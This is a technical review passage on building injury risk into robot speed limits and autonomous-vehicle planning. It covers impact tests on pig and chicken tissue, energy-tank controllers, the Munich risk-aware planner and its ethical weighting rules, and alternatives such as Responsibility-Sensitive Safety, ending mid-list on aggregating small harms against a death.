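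Researchers dropped weights of about 0.5 to 8 kg onto pig dew claws, which resemble fingers, and onto chicken drumsticks, with 351 impacts on the claws and 117 on the drumsticks. The weights ended in a wedge, a pointed corner or a 1.5 mm sheet, and struck at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. A support held the tissue in place to simulate a robot trapping a hand against a table.

On the pig claws, most impacts left only imprints or cuts in the skin. With a mass of 2.6 kg, the sheet injured bone at speeds above 1 metre per second. The researchers concluded that a robot could avoid cuts and deeper injuries at speeds up to 0.5 metres per second, and sometimes up to 1, depending on its reflected mass. But much of the same team wrote in their next paper that 0.25 metres per second had easily caused cuts in these tests, and that the masses which left only imprints were mostly below 4 kg.

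The wedge cut pig skin at an average of 1,279 N but chicken skin at 93 N. Skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick, compared with up to 6 mm for pig skin and at most 1.5 mm for chicken skin. Slaughterhouses also toughen pig skin by treating it with heat. The force at which a wedge would cut a human hand therefore remains very uncertain until someone tests human skin. Pigs are the better substitute for human bone, because their claws broke at forces similar to those that broke human fingers in earlier tests on cadavers.

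The team then used the data to set speeds for a real robot. They chose a posture with a reflected mass of 1.5 kg and had the arm push a screwdriver into pig claws against a wall at 0.1 metres per second. The screwdriver hit the bone in 16 of 19 attempts and left 8 skin imprints, but caused no cuts or deeper injuries. When the arm pushed a circuit board at 0.2 metres per second with a reflected mass of 1.9 kg, all 13 attempts left imprints and nothing worse. Both speeds are lower than the 0.5 metres per second in the general conclusion.

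In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the work for hands that are free to move. They ran 720 impacts using two pendulums, one carrying the tool and the other a piece of pig foot. The table shows how often the tool cut the skin. In each pair, the first figure is for a lighter arm (2.6 kg) and the second for a heavier one (6.4 kg).

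| Shape | Speeds up to 2 m/s | Below 1 m/s | Below 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 20%, 32% | 0%, 8% | 0%, 0% |
| Pointed corner | 54%, 63% | 25%, 32% | 0%, 17% |
| Thin sheet | 41%, 40% | 6%, 6% | 0%, 0% |

No impact below 1 metre per second injured tendon or bone. The masses and speeds that caused injuries were more than double those in the clamped tests, which supports setting separate limits for free and trapped hands.

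The percentages are shares of the impacts in the experiment, which covered a range of masses and speeds. A robot that usually moves at about 1 metre per second would have a different chance of cutting someone than one that usually moves more slowly. To estimate the risk in a factory, an engineer should use the result for the robot's actual mass and speed, even though each result is based on only a few impacts.

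### Keeping other controllers within the limit

Newer controllers often put the limit in a safety filter, a layer between the software that performs the task and the motors. The filter takes each command and changes it as little as possible to keep the arm within its limit. One common type uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the arm is from its limit. For a fixed speed limit, the filter can require

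$$\frac{dv}{dt} \le \gamma\,(v_{\max} - v)$$

The constant *γ* sets how quickly the arm's speed may approach the limit. If *γ* is 5 per second and the limit is 0.63 metres per second, an arm moving at 0.53 metres per second may accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared, and an arm already at the limit must not accelerate.

Another method limits energy instead of speed. The controller tracks an energy budget, called an energy tank, and the motors can add energy to the arm only while some of the budget remains. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets the size of this budget from the ISO limits. According to Zanella and colleagues, the controller can also adjust the budget for the nearest body part, and it accounts for energy that a person adds by pushing the arm.

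This controller keeps the arm's entire kinetic energy below what the tissue can absorb, as if the person were always trapped. For a 10 kg robot near a person's chest, this assumption lowers the speed limit only from 0.63 to 0.56 metres per second. Near a free hand, it lowers the limit from 1.36 to 0.32 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues consider this unnecessarily slow unless the person might be trapped.

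An energy tank can also restrict a controller that learns by trial and error. Zanella and colleagues cite a study in which a deep reinforcement learning agent learned to complete its task while staying under an energy threshold. The tank sets this threshold, so the limit can apply both during and after training. The protection depends on how much energy the designer puts in the tank. Researchers often use tanks to prove that a robot will remain stable. A 20-joule tank can do that and still allow more than twelve times the energy that the ISO limit permits for the chest.

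Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to raise the speed limit by lowering the mass a person would feel in a collision. Their controller makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and they enter this lower mass in the ISO formula. In simulations of a three-joint arm and a Franka arm, they report higher speeds than with conventional controllers, within the ISO limits. But if the first phase of an impact is too fast for any controller to influence, as Vorndamme and colleagues argue, the person would at first feel the arm's physical mass, and the formula would allow too high a speed. Measuring the force of real impacts would show whether this happens.

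Limiting a robot's speed before contact also does little to prevent the crushing that can follow. Vorndamme and colleagues write that this crushing causes most real injuries from robots, and especially deaths. The only standardised reaction to contact is to stop quickly, but a stopped arm may keep a person pinned. The researchers designed ten alternative reactions and a procedure for choosing the safe one for each situation. They don't use machine learning to make that choice because a learned system can't yet provide the guarantees that safety standards require.

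Some robots are meant to stay in contact with people. A robot that lifts a patient or guides an injured arm through exercises may touch the person for minutes at a time, so its speed before contact is a poor measure of the risk. Current standards don't adequately cover these cases. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, argue that limits for such robots would have to account for how long the load lasts, how often it returns and whether the tissue has time to recover.

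## Adding expected harm to a vehicle's planning cost

Unlike a robot arm, a car that slowed for every small risk would hold up traffic and might be hit from behind, so its planner has to weigh expected harm against progress. The Munich planner does this explicitly, and its code is public.

### From sampled paths to one choice

The planner starts from a reference path along the middle of the lane. It describes any position by its distance along this path and its sideways offset from it. It generates candidate paths by combining several final offsets with several final speeds, so five offsets and six speeds would give 30 candidates. Smooth curves connect the car's present motion to each end point.

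Each path covers the next 2 seconds. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis on the planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), reports that planning further ahead took more computing time without significantly improving the results.

A neural network then predicts where other road users will go. Its inputs are up to 2 seconds of each road user's past movement, the movements of others nearby and an image of the road map. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network gives each road user's most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner adds up the probability of all positions where the road user would overlap with the self-driving vehicle, which gives the chance of a collision at that moment.

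The planner multiplies this chance by the harm value from its delta-v curves. For road user *i* and path *u*, the risk is the highest product at any moment *t*:

$$R_i(u) = \max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

It takes the highest value because the chances at successive moments are not independent. A cyclist who is in the way after 1 second is probably still there a tenth of a second later, so adding the two risks would count much of the same danger twice. However, a path that stays dangerously close to a cyclist for 2 seconds can get the same score as one that comes equally close for an instant.

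Next, the planner sorts the paths into four validity levels. The lowest level holds paths that the car physically can't follow, the second holds paths that lead to a collision, the third holds paths whose risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, and the highest holds valid paths. The planner considers only the paths in the highest level that isn't empty.

If there are valid paths, it gives each one a cost:

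$$J = w_R J_{\mathrm{risk}} + w_M J_{\mathrm{mobility}} + w_C J_{\mathrm{comfort}}$$

*J*_risk combines the risks to everyone nearby, *J*_mobility covers slow progress, and *J*_comfort covers harsh acceleration and jerky motion. Each part has its own weight *w*. The car follows the lowest-cost path for one time step, and then the planner starts again with new paths.

### How the weight on travel time decides an overtaking

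Suppose a car with a target speed of 14 metres per second comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5. The plan covers too little time to measure the car's total delay, so the mobility cost depends on how far the car's speed falls below the target. In this invented example, each 0.000001 of expected harm adds 1 point to the planning cost, and each metre per second below the target adds 1, 5 or 30 points, depending on the travel weight.

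| Path | Expected harm, per million | Speed below target | Comfort cost | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 5 | Total, weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4 | 9 m/s | 0 | 13 | 49 | 274 |
| Pass wide | 30 | 2 m/s | 3 | 35 | 43 | 93 |
| Pass close | 60 | 1 m/s | 1 | 62 | 66 | 91 |

The car follows the cyclist if the travel weight is below about 4.1, passes wide if the weight is between 4.1 and 28, and passes close if it is above 28.

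The maximum acceptable risk rules out some maneuvers regardless of the travel weight. A limit of 50 in a million rules out the close pass. A limit of 20 in a million rules out both passes, so the car follows the cyclist even at a travel weight of 30.

Geisslinger simulated a similar case, in which a car approaches a slow scooter from behind on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit on risk, the cost of driving slowly outweighed the risk of overtaking, and the car overtook. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, it stayed behind, although the software had no rule about following distance. This required the planner to look far enough ahead. With a horizon of 1 second, it couldn't properly assess the risk of overtaking, so the car could enter a dangerous situation before detecting the danger.

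When no path satisfies the limit, the planner ranks the paths by risk alone, ignoring comfort and mobility. Geisslinger and colleagues justify this by citing ethics committees, which want safety to be the highest objective.

Suppose a truck appears while the car in the example is passing the cyclist. Finishing the pass now carries an expected harm of 300 in a million, while braking hard to drop back carries 180. Finishing adds 5 points for discomfort and none for speed. Dropping back adds 90 points for discomfort and, because it leaves the car 8 metres per second below its target speed, another 40 at a travel weight of 5. The full formula gives 305 points for finishing and 310 for dropping back, so the car would take the more dangerous path to avoid braking hard and losing speed. It would drop back if it ranked the two paths by risk alone.

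Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They suggest the current safety level of human drivers as a first indication for the limit, but expect people to accept driverless cars only if they are much safer than that.

Small changes in such weights can change which path a car takes. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues scored four ways for a car to handle a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal (*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, 2025). The score combined a policymaker's interest in lane discipline, a driver's interest in saving time and a cyclist's interest in space and comfort. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

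That ranking shows a risk of equal weights, since the closest pass ranked first even though the cyclist's interests made up a third of the score. The researchers chose the scoring functions by hand, without using injury data. They also cite Kirchmair and Paulo, who found it unclear how the Munich planner's developers had selected its ethical principles and how the planner resolves conflicts between them.

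### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. The standard planner ignored risk, the selfish planner counted only the risk to its own car, and the ethical planner counted the risk to everyone.

The comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most risks were close to zero. The ethical and selfish planners, which both counted risk, lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The risk to the planner's own car was about the same under both, but the ethical planner substantially lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

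The predicted risk to other road users was clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, but the harm those road users suffered in simulated accidents was similar with both. The researchers attribute this mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

Geisslinger's thesis gives figures for another run of the 2,000 scenarios, in which the ethical planner's weights came from a survey. The table shows the sum of the harm values for all the accidents. Each harm value is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, so a total of 1.50 means about 1.5 expected serious injuries.

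| Group | Ethical | Selfish | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 9.48 | 8.97 | 12.30 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | 1.50 | 3.41 | 7.75 |
| All other road users | 4.23 | 3.16 | 8.63 |
| Total | 15.21 | 15.54 | 28.68 |

The selfish planner cut total harm by almost half compared with a planner that ignored risk. Replacing it with the ethical planner cut harm by only another 2%, which could easily be chance with so few accidents. The ethical planner mainly redistributed harm. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by more than half, while harm to the car itself and the remaining road users rose somewhat. Geisslinger notes that the planners' paths look almost the same in any single scenario, so an observer would struggle to tell which planner a car used.

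Adding a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 14.13, and tightening the limit to 1 in 100,000 reduced it to 12.00. Tightening it further, to 1 in a million, raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed courses and never react. A car that slows or stops to avoid a risk may therefore be hit by one that would have braked in real traffic.

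Tightening the risk limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raised the standard planner's average risk by about a fifth. This is probably because the planner more often found no path within the limit and, without a risk cost, could not distinguish slightly excessive risks from extreme ones. The ethical planner's average risk barely rose at the strictest limit, which supports ranking paths by risk when none meets it.

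The simulation also used the planner's own harm model to calculate the harm from each accident, so it can show how the planner redistributes estimated harm but not whether the injury estimates are right. When the journal version came out in February 2023, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said it had tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR.

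### Severity that depends on how vehicles collide

The Munich harm model already distinguishes between areas of impact. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, developed a method that accounts for which parts of both vehicles meet. They cover each vehicle with overlapping circles, for example one for the front, one for the middle and one for the rear. Three circles per vehicle give nine pairs, and each pair can have its own severity formula. The circles cover slightly more than the vehicle, so the method tends to overestimate the chance of a collision.

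In one test, a car travelling at 50 km/h hit the side of a stationary car. The estimated risk peaked at 121,000 units for a hit on the middle, 107,000 near the front and 69,000 near the back. With three circles representing each vehicle, each estimate took about 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop, less than 0.01 milliseconds longer than estimating collision probability alone. The researchers consider this fast enough for real-time planning, but they did not test the method in a planner. A planner that checked 30 paths at 20 moments each would need 600 estimates per road user, which would take about a quarter of a second unless it ran them in parallel.

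The severity formula in these tests uses kinetic energy and hand-set weights, with no injury data. For a head-on crash, it is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\,\mu\,(v_A^2 + v_B^2)$$

where *w* is the weight for that pair of circles and *μ* is the combined mass of the two vehicles, calculated as for robot contact. The robot formula, however, uses the square of the closing speed. For cars meeting head-on at 15 and 5 metres per second, the closing speed is 20 and its square is 400, while the researchers' formula uses 225 + 25 = 250. If the faster car runs into the back of the slower one, the closing speed is 10 and its square is 100, while their formula for rear-end crashes uses 225 − 25 = 200. Before any weighting, the head-on crash therefore scores only 1.25 times as high as the rear-end crash, when the energy absorbed is four times as great.

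Energy is also a poor measure of harm to cyclists. At the same closing speed, a crash between two 1,500 kg cars dissipates almost nine times as much energy as a crash between one such car and a cyclist weighing 90 kg with the bicycle, though the cyclist is far more likely to be badly hurt. The method accepts any severity function, so a designer could replace the energy formula with injury risk curves for each type of road user.

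### Harm in the reward of a learning system

Some developers train a car's software by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in simulation and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, subtract a penalty for expected harm from the reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{risk}} = -w_{\mathrm{risk}} \sum_i P_i H_i$$

*P*ᵢ is the probability of hitting road user *i*. It is zero when a collision is more than 1.5 seconds away and rises towards 1 as the collision gets closer. The same product also appears in separate safety constraints, because combining safety and performance in a single reward can teach the software to take risks for better performance.

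*H*ᵢ is the change in the car's own velocity, so when the car hits a cyclist, it measures harm to the car's occupants rather than to the cyclist. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist and bicycle with a combined mass of 90 kg at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car's velocity changes by 0.6 metres per second and the cyclist's by 9.4. If the car hits another 1,500 kg car at the same closing speed, its velocity changes by 5 metres per second. The harm term is therefore about a ninth as large for hitting the cyclist as for hitting the other car.

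The researchers compensated by manually giving vulnerable road users a higher priority. They tested the system at a simulated junction where a cyclist ran a red light while one car followed a metre behind and another drove alongside. The system collided in 9% of runs, compared with 16.5% to 46% for eight other learning methods, and hit the cyclist in 2%. Without the manual priority, it collided in 18% of runs and hit the cyclist in 9%.

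These results come from about 100 runs at one junction, with perfect information about everyone's position. They suggest that much of the cyclist's protection came from the priority. In the Munich planner, an engineer can inspect the cost of each path and change a weight. This system is harder to correct because its harm terms are active only during training, so changing them means training the software again.

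### Rules of safe distance and duty

Another approach is to have cars follow rules about safe distance and duty instead of minimising harm. A well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Geisslinger and colleagues describe its guarantee as one of not being responsible for any accident. Its central idea is that a car should stay far enough back to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. In a simplified form, the gap is

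$$d = v_r\,\tau + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, *b*_r and *b*_f are their braking rates, and *τ* is the rear vehicle's reaction time. If both travel at 20 metres per second, the rear vehicle reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the front vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then the gap must be 20 + 50 − 25 = 45 metres.

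This rule needs no injury curve or severity weight, and an inspector can check it from positions and speeds. It also prevents the car from closing the gap to save time, whereas a cost function may let the passengers' convenience outweigh a risk to someone else.

But the rule requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. If the designer assumes that the front vehicle brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to about 37 metres, and the car may hit a vehicle that brakes harder. Avoiding blame also gives little guidance once someone else's mistake has made every path dangerous. For example, hitting a pedestrian who steps out illegally is likely to do less harm at 20 km/h than at 50 km/h, even if the car isn't to blame at either speed.

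Strict rules can also conflict with how people drive. Suryana and colleagues describe a real case in which Tesla's driver-assistance software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road while a human driver overtook illegally. Geisslinger prefers to set an acceptable level of risk and derive the car's behaviour from it, as in the scooter scenario.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) combines rules with estimates of risk. It ranks the rules by importance and gives each one a measure of risk and a threshold. Paths whose risk is below a rule's threshold count as equally good under that rule, so less important rules can decide between them.

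In the paper's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding a collision with them ranks above staying in lane, which ranks above both traffic flow and comfort. The squared speed at impact represents the severity of a collision.

| Action | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Impact speed | Expected squared speed |
|---|---|---|---|
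| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | 0 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | 0 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going. Otherwise it stops or moves over, depending on how far it is allowed to leave its lane. If the designer instead limits the squared speed of the worst possible impact to a value between 175 and 225, the car slows gently, although this has the highest expected severity of the four options.

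If the rules are ranked, no amount of comfort can make up for exceeding the threshold for hitting a pedestrian. But the designer still has to choose that threshold and decide whether it applies to the average or the worst outcome. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every choice. The Munich planner is similar in that it applies a risk threshold before it compares costs. The main difference is that it then weighs the remaining risk against speed and comfort.

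### What is known about cars on the road

There is little public evidence about the cost functions in deployed cars. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patent awarded to Google in which a car is stopped behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and could move into the left lane to see better. The patent multiplies the penalty for each bad outcome by its probability. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a penalty of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so it adds 2 points. Interfering with a planned right turn has a penalty of 50 and is certain, so it adds 50.

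This has the same form as an expected-harm cost, and in the example the inconvenience counts 25 times as much as the crash risk. But the numbers are only illustrative, and a patent doesn't show that any car uses the method. Waymo considers the likelihood of serious injury in its published tests, but it does so to judge the finished software, which doesn't reveal how the software chooses a path.

An outsider can't tell why a car behaves as it does just by watching it. It might stay behind a cyclist because of a no-passing rule, a risk limit, a high weight on expected harm, or behaviour learned in training. To tell these apart, an outsider would need the planner's code and training details, or tests that vary the risk and the delay separately.

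## Combining risks to different people

A car driving between a truck and a cyclist can lower the cyclist's risk by moving closer to the truck, but this raises the risk to its own passengers. The risk term in a planning cost has to combine these risks into one number, and the way it combines them determines how much risk each person bears.

Suppose a car can take either of two paths past three people. Any collision would have a harm value of 0.5, so the risks differ only with the chance of a collision. The example uses risks far higher than those in normal traffic to keep the numbers readable.

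| Path | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.026 |

Path B has the lower total, but it more than doubles the risk to person 1.

### The Munich planner's four rules

Geisslinger and colleagues combine four rules. One is to keep the average risk low. For *n* people with risks *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, the average is

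$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

This gives 0.0100 for path A and 0.0087 for path B, so it favours B.

The equality rule uses the average gap between the risks of any two people:

$$J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

Every gap is zero on path A. The gaps on path B are 0.023, 0.023 and 0, which average 0.0153, so this rule favours A.

The worst-harm rule looks only at the most severe injury that a path could cause, however unlikely it is:

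$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

*H*ᵢ is the harm to person *i* in a collision, and the exponent *γ* is at least 1. Both paths have a worst harm of 0.5, so this rule doesn't distinguish between them.

The last rule gives less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. Each person gets a number *r*ᵢ from 0 (not responsible) to just under 1, and the planner subtracts part of that person's risk from the average. In the version in Geisslinger's thesis, the whole risk cost is

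$$J_{\mathrm{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i R_i$$

Geisslinger uses several rules because each of the first three can lead to a bad choice on its own. The average rule would select a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm to one person over a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 to each of two people. The equality rule would select the greatest harm to two people for certain over a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 to only one of them. The worst-harm rule would select certain harms of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to another over a 50% chance of the greatest harm to each of them.

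When the rules favor different paths, the choice depends on their weights. If nobody is responsible for the danger, the car takes path B only if the weight on the average is more than 11.5 times the weight on equality. Geisslinger took weights from an online survey in which 247 people answered nine questions. Each question offered two options, and each option specified a chance of collision and an amount of harm for two people. The mean weights were 0.53 for the average, 0.35 for worst harm and 0.12 for equality, so the car takes path A.

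To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. A person who would be hit outside that area counts as responsible. Motor vehicles also get a small value of *r* whatever they do, because their mass and speed add more danger to traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from counting on a car to stop and stepping in front of it.

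Suppose person 1 has run a red light and gets an *r* of 0.5. The discounted average falls to 0.0083 on path A and 0.0047 on path B. With the survey weights, the car now takes path B, which exposes person 1 to more than twice the risk.

That decision may be based on a mistake. Geisslinger describes a vehicle that seems to be at fault because the driverless car can't see the other vehicle it is reacting to. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker. The planner's 2,000 simulated scenarios did not test this rule, because the other road users in them never react to the car.

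### Testing the formulas

Dividing by the number of people makes one person's risk count for less when others are nearby. Suppose passing a cyclist carries a risk of 0.010, while staying behind carries no risk but a penalty of 0.005 for lost comfort and progress. If only the cyclist is counted, the average risk of passing is 0.010 and the car stays behind. If nine people standing safely on the pavement are also counted, the average falls to 0.001 and the car passes, although the cyclist is in just as much danger. Adding the equality term at the same weight raises the penalty for passing only to 0.003, so the car still passes.

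The researchers divide by the number of people so that the same weights work on empty and crowded roads. This doesn't affect the choice between paths A and B, because the same three people are present in both, but it changes the trade-off between risk and everything else. Adding the risks without dividing would prevent bystanders from diluting the cyclist's risk. The planner's maximum acceptable risk also limits this effect, because bystanders do not change the cyclist's own risk.

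The equality term has a different flaw, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a path C is the same as path A except that person 3's risk is 0.001. Path C is better for person 3 and no worse for anyone else. But at equal weights, its average risk of 0.007 and average gap of 0.006 give it a score of 0.013, while path A scores 0.010. The planner would therefore choose path A, which makes person 3's risk ten times as high without helping anybody.

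More generally, raising the risk of the safest person lowers the combined cost whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on the average. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their published test, which meet this condition. The survey weights avoid the problem when nobody is responsible for the danger, because equality then has less than a quarter of the weight of the average.

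The responsibility discount can again reward the car for endangering someone. In the journal version of the formula, the researchers divided the sum of the risks by the number of people but did not divide the discount. With three people and an *r* of 0.5, a responsible person's risk adds a third of its value to the cost but subtracts half. Endangering that person would therefore lower the cost, which is the opposite of what the researchers intended. Geisslinger's thesis corrects this by dividing the discount too. Even then, with the equality term and the survey weights, raising the risk of the safest person present lowers the cost if that person's *r* is above about 0.55.

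The worst-harm term causes the most trouble because it doesn't account for how likely the harm is, yet it is added to risks that are usually tiny. On path A, each person has a 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. Suppose that on path D each person has a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.4, so everyone's risk is four times as high. If *γ* is 1 and the weights are equal, the total is 0.010 + 0.5 = 0.51 for path A and 0.040 + 0.4 = 0.44 for path D. The planner chooses path D because its worst possible injury is slightly milder.

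Geisslinger chose the exponent to bring the average worst-harm cost into the same range as the other terms. With an exponent of 7, path A has a cost of about 0.018 and path D about 0.042, so the planner chooses correctly. However, a harm of 0.5 now counts 78,125 times as much as a harm of 0.1, instead of five times as much.

The exponent also barely shrinks harms close to 1. A path with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9 would have a cost of about 0.48. The planner would choose path D over it, even though path D has more than 100,000 times the expected harm. The planner's calculations often include very unlikely collisions, because its bell-shaped forecasts give some probability even to positions that a road user could never reach.

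Geisslinger also ran the 2,000 scenarios with each of the first three rules on its own. The table gives the total harm from simulated accidents under each rule and, for comparison, under the planner that ignores risk.

| Group | Average only | Equality only | Worst harm only | Risk ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 9.32 | 14.74 | 16.26 | 12.30 |
| All other road users | 5.58 | 5.50 | 11.65 | 16.38 |
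| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users (included above) | 1.58 | 0.89 | 5.10 | 7.75 |
| Total | 14.90 | 20.24 | 27.91 | 28.68 |

The worst-harm rule did barely better overall than ignoring risk, and worse for the car's occupants. The equality rule protected vulnerable road users best. Compared with the average rule, it reduced harm to them by 0.69 but increased harm to the car by 5.42, partly because the car can also hit fixed objects. Accidents were few, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

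### Are these the right rules?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the Munich researchers' choice of rules. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that some of the principles had been taken out of context and that the principles can directly conflict with each other.

Geisslinger traces the worst-harm rule to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. His argument for focusing on the worst outcome relied on their having no basis for estimating their chances. That main reason for ignoring the chances does not apply to a planner, which has estimates of them.

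The average and equality rules can disagree, as paths A and B show. This is less of a problem in itself, because any cost function with several terms needs weights to settle such disagreements, but those weights are difficult to justify.

Geisslinger's thesis, submitted in October 2023, argues for combining the rules because any one of them used alone fails in some cases. It also reports that the first three rules, suitably weighted, could reproduce all nine answers of 80.6% of the survey's participants. They could reproduce a random set of nine answers only about 7% of the time. This is good evidence that people care about something like these three rules when they compare simple options.

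The survey is much weaker evidence for using the resulting weights in a car. Its questions used large probabilities, such as 80%, while probabilities in traffic are usually close to zero. Since the worst-harm term ignores probability, a weight that gives sensible answers in the survey can make that term dominate the decision on the road. The participants were also mostly men, many of them in their twenties, and many came from Germany. Geisslinger calls the mean of their weights a compromise rather than a consensus.

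### Whose view of the risk counts

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own predictions. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the car should also account for how well others can predict its movements. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may correctly predict that it has enough room, but it may still surprise the other driver.

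Their planner therefore makes two estimates of the risk between the car and each other road user. One uses the car's uncertainty about the other person and the severity of a crash for the car. The other uses the other person's uncertainty about the car and the severity for that person. The planner averages each kind of estimate over the other road users, and the collective cost is halfway between the two results:

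$$J_{\mathrm{collective}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(J_{\mathrm{own}} + J_{\mathrm{others}}\right)$$

The researchers say the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. This criticism is fair about uncertainty, but the Munich harm model does estimate severity separately for each party.

Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three versions of their planner in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a US highway. One version counted only the car's own risk, another counted only the risk to others, and the third used the collective cost. In one scenario, the car that counted only its own risk turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two versions waited. In another, the car using the collective cost merged into a narrow gap when others could easily predict its movements, and waited for a wider one when they could not.

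Using the collective cost instead of counting only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages alone don't show whether total risk fell, because the starting risks may differ. If the car began with 100 units of risk and one other person with 40, an 8% rise for the car would add 8 units and a 15% fall for the other person would remove only 6. But the researchers also compared overall risk, and it was no higher with the collective cost than when only the car's own risk was counted.

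Counting only the risk to others gave the worst overall result. It put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost did.

How much others benefit from the collective cost also depends on how uncertain people are assumed to be about the car's movements. Researchers have few models of how people predict a driverless car's movements, so the team set this uncertainty by hand at three levels. The simulation shows how a car would behave given the correct level of uncertainty, but a real car would have to estimate it.

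### When adding up harm misleads

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *Quantifying Harm* that the more basic idea of adding up everyone's expected harm can give answers most people would reject. For example, one policy might be certain to harm a particular person, while another gives each of *n* people a 1 in *n* chance of the same harm. The total expected harm is the same, but people find the first policy especially troubling because it singles out one victim. Path B also singles out one person, but to a lesser degree.

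One proposal is to add a penalty when an identifiable group, which can be a single person, suffers much more than average. Suppose the penalty applies when someone's risk exceeds the average by more than 0.010. On path B, person 1 exceeds it by 0.0153, so the path's total becomes 0.026 plus the penalty. Path A then has the lower total if the penalty is greater than 0.004.

This rule handles path C better than the equality term does. Nobody's risk on path C is far above the average, so the rule adds no penalty, and path C's total of 0.021 is lower than path A's 0.030.

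A large penalty can still cause levelling down. If the risks to persons 2 and 3 on path B rose from 0.001 to 0.020, person 1 would no longer stand out and the penalty would disappear. With a penalty above 0.038, the planner would prefer this worse version of path B to the original. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the penalty could be large enough to prevent the planner from singling out a group whenever there is an alternative, but a penalty that large can cause levelling down.

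They also consider replacing probabilities with the weights that people seem to give them. In one example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, and driving 20% slower halves it. Adding up expected harm favours the slower speed, but most people prefer to drive at the limit. Treating the extra chance of death as zero reproduces this preference.

That explains what people choose but doesn't justify programming a car to do the same. Across a billion trips, the extra 1 in 2 million chance of death would amount to 500 deaths. Beckers and colleagues mention a case in which the way people weighted risks did harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the risk of another attack, and deaths rose significantly as a result.

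### Can many small harms outweigh a death?

A planner that gives minor injuries any fixed weight and adds them up will treat a large enough number of them as worse than a death. Under the official US weights, that number is 333. On the Munich harm scale, no number of bruises outweighs a death.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle about this from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares three events:

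- One person dies early.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

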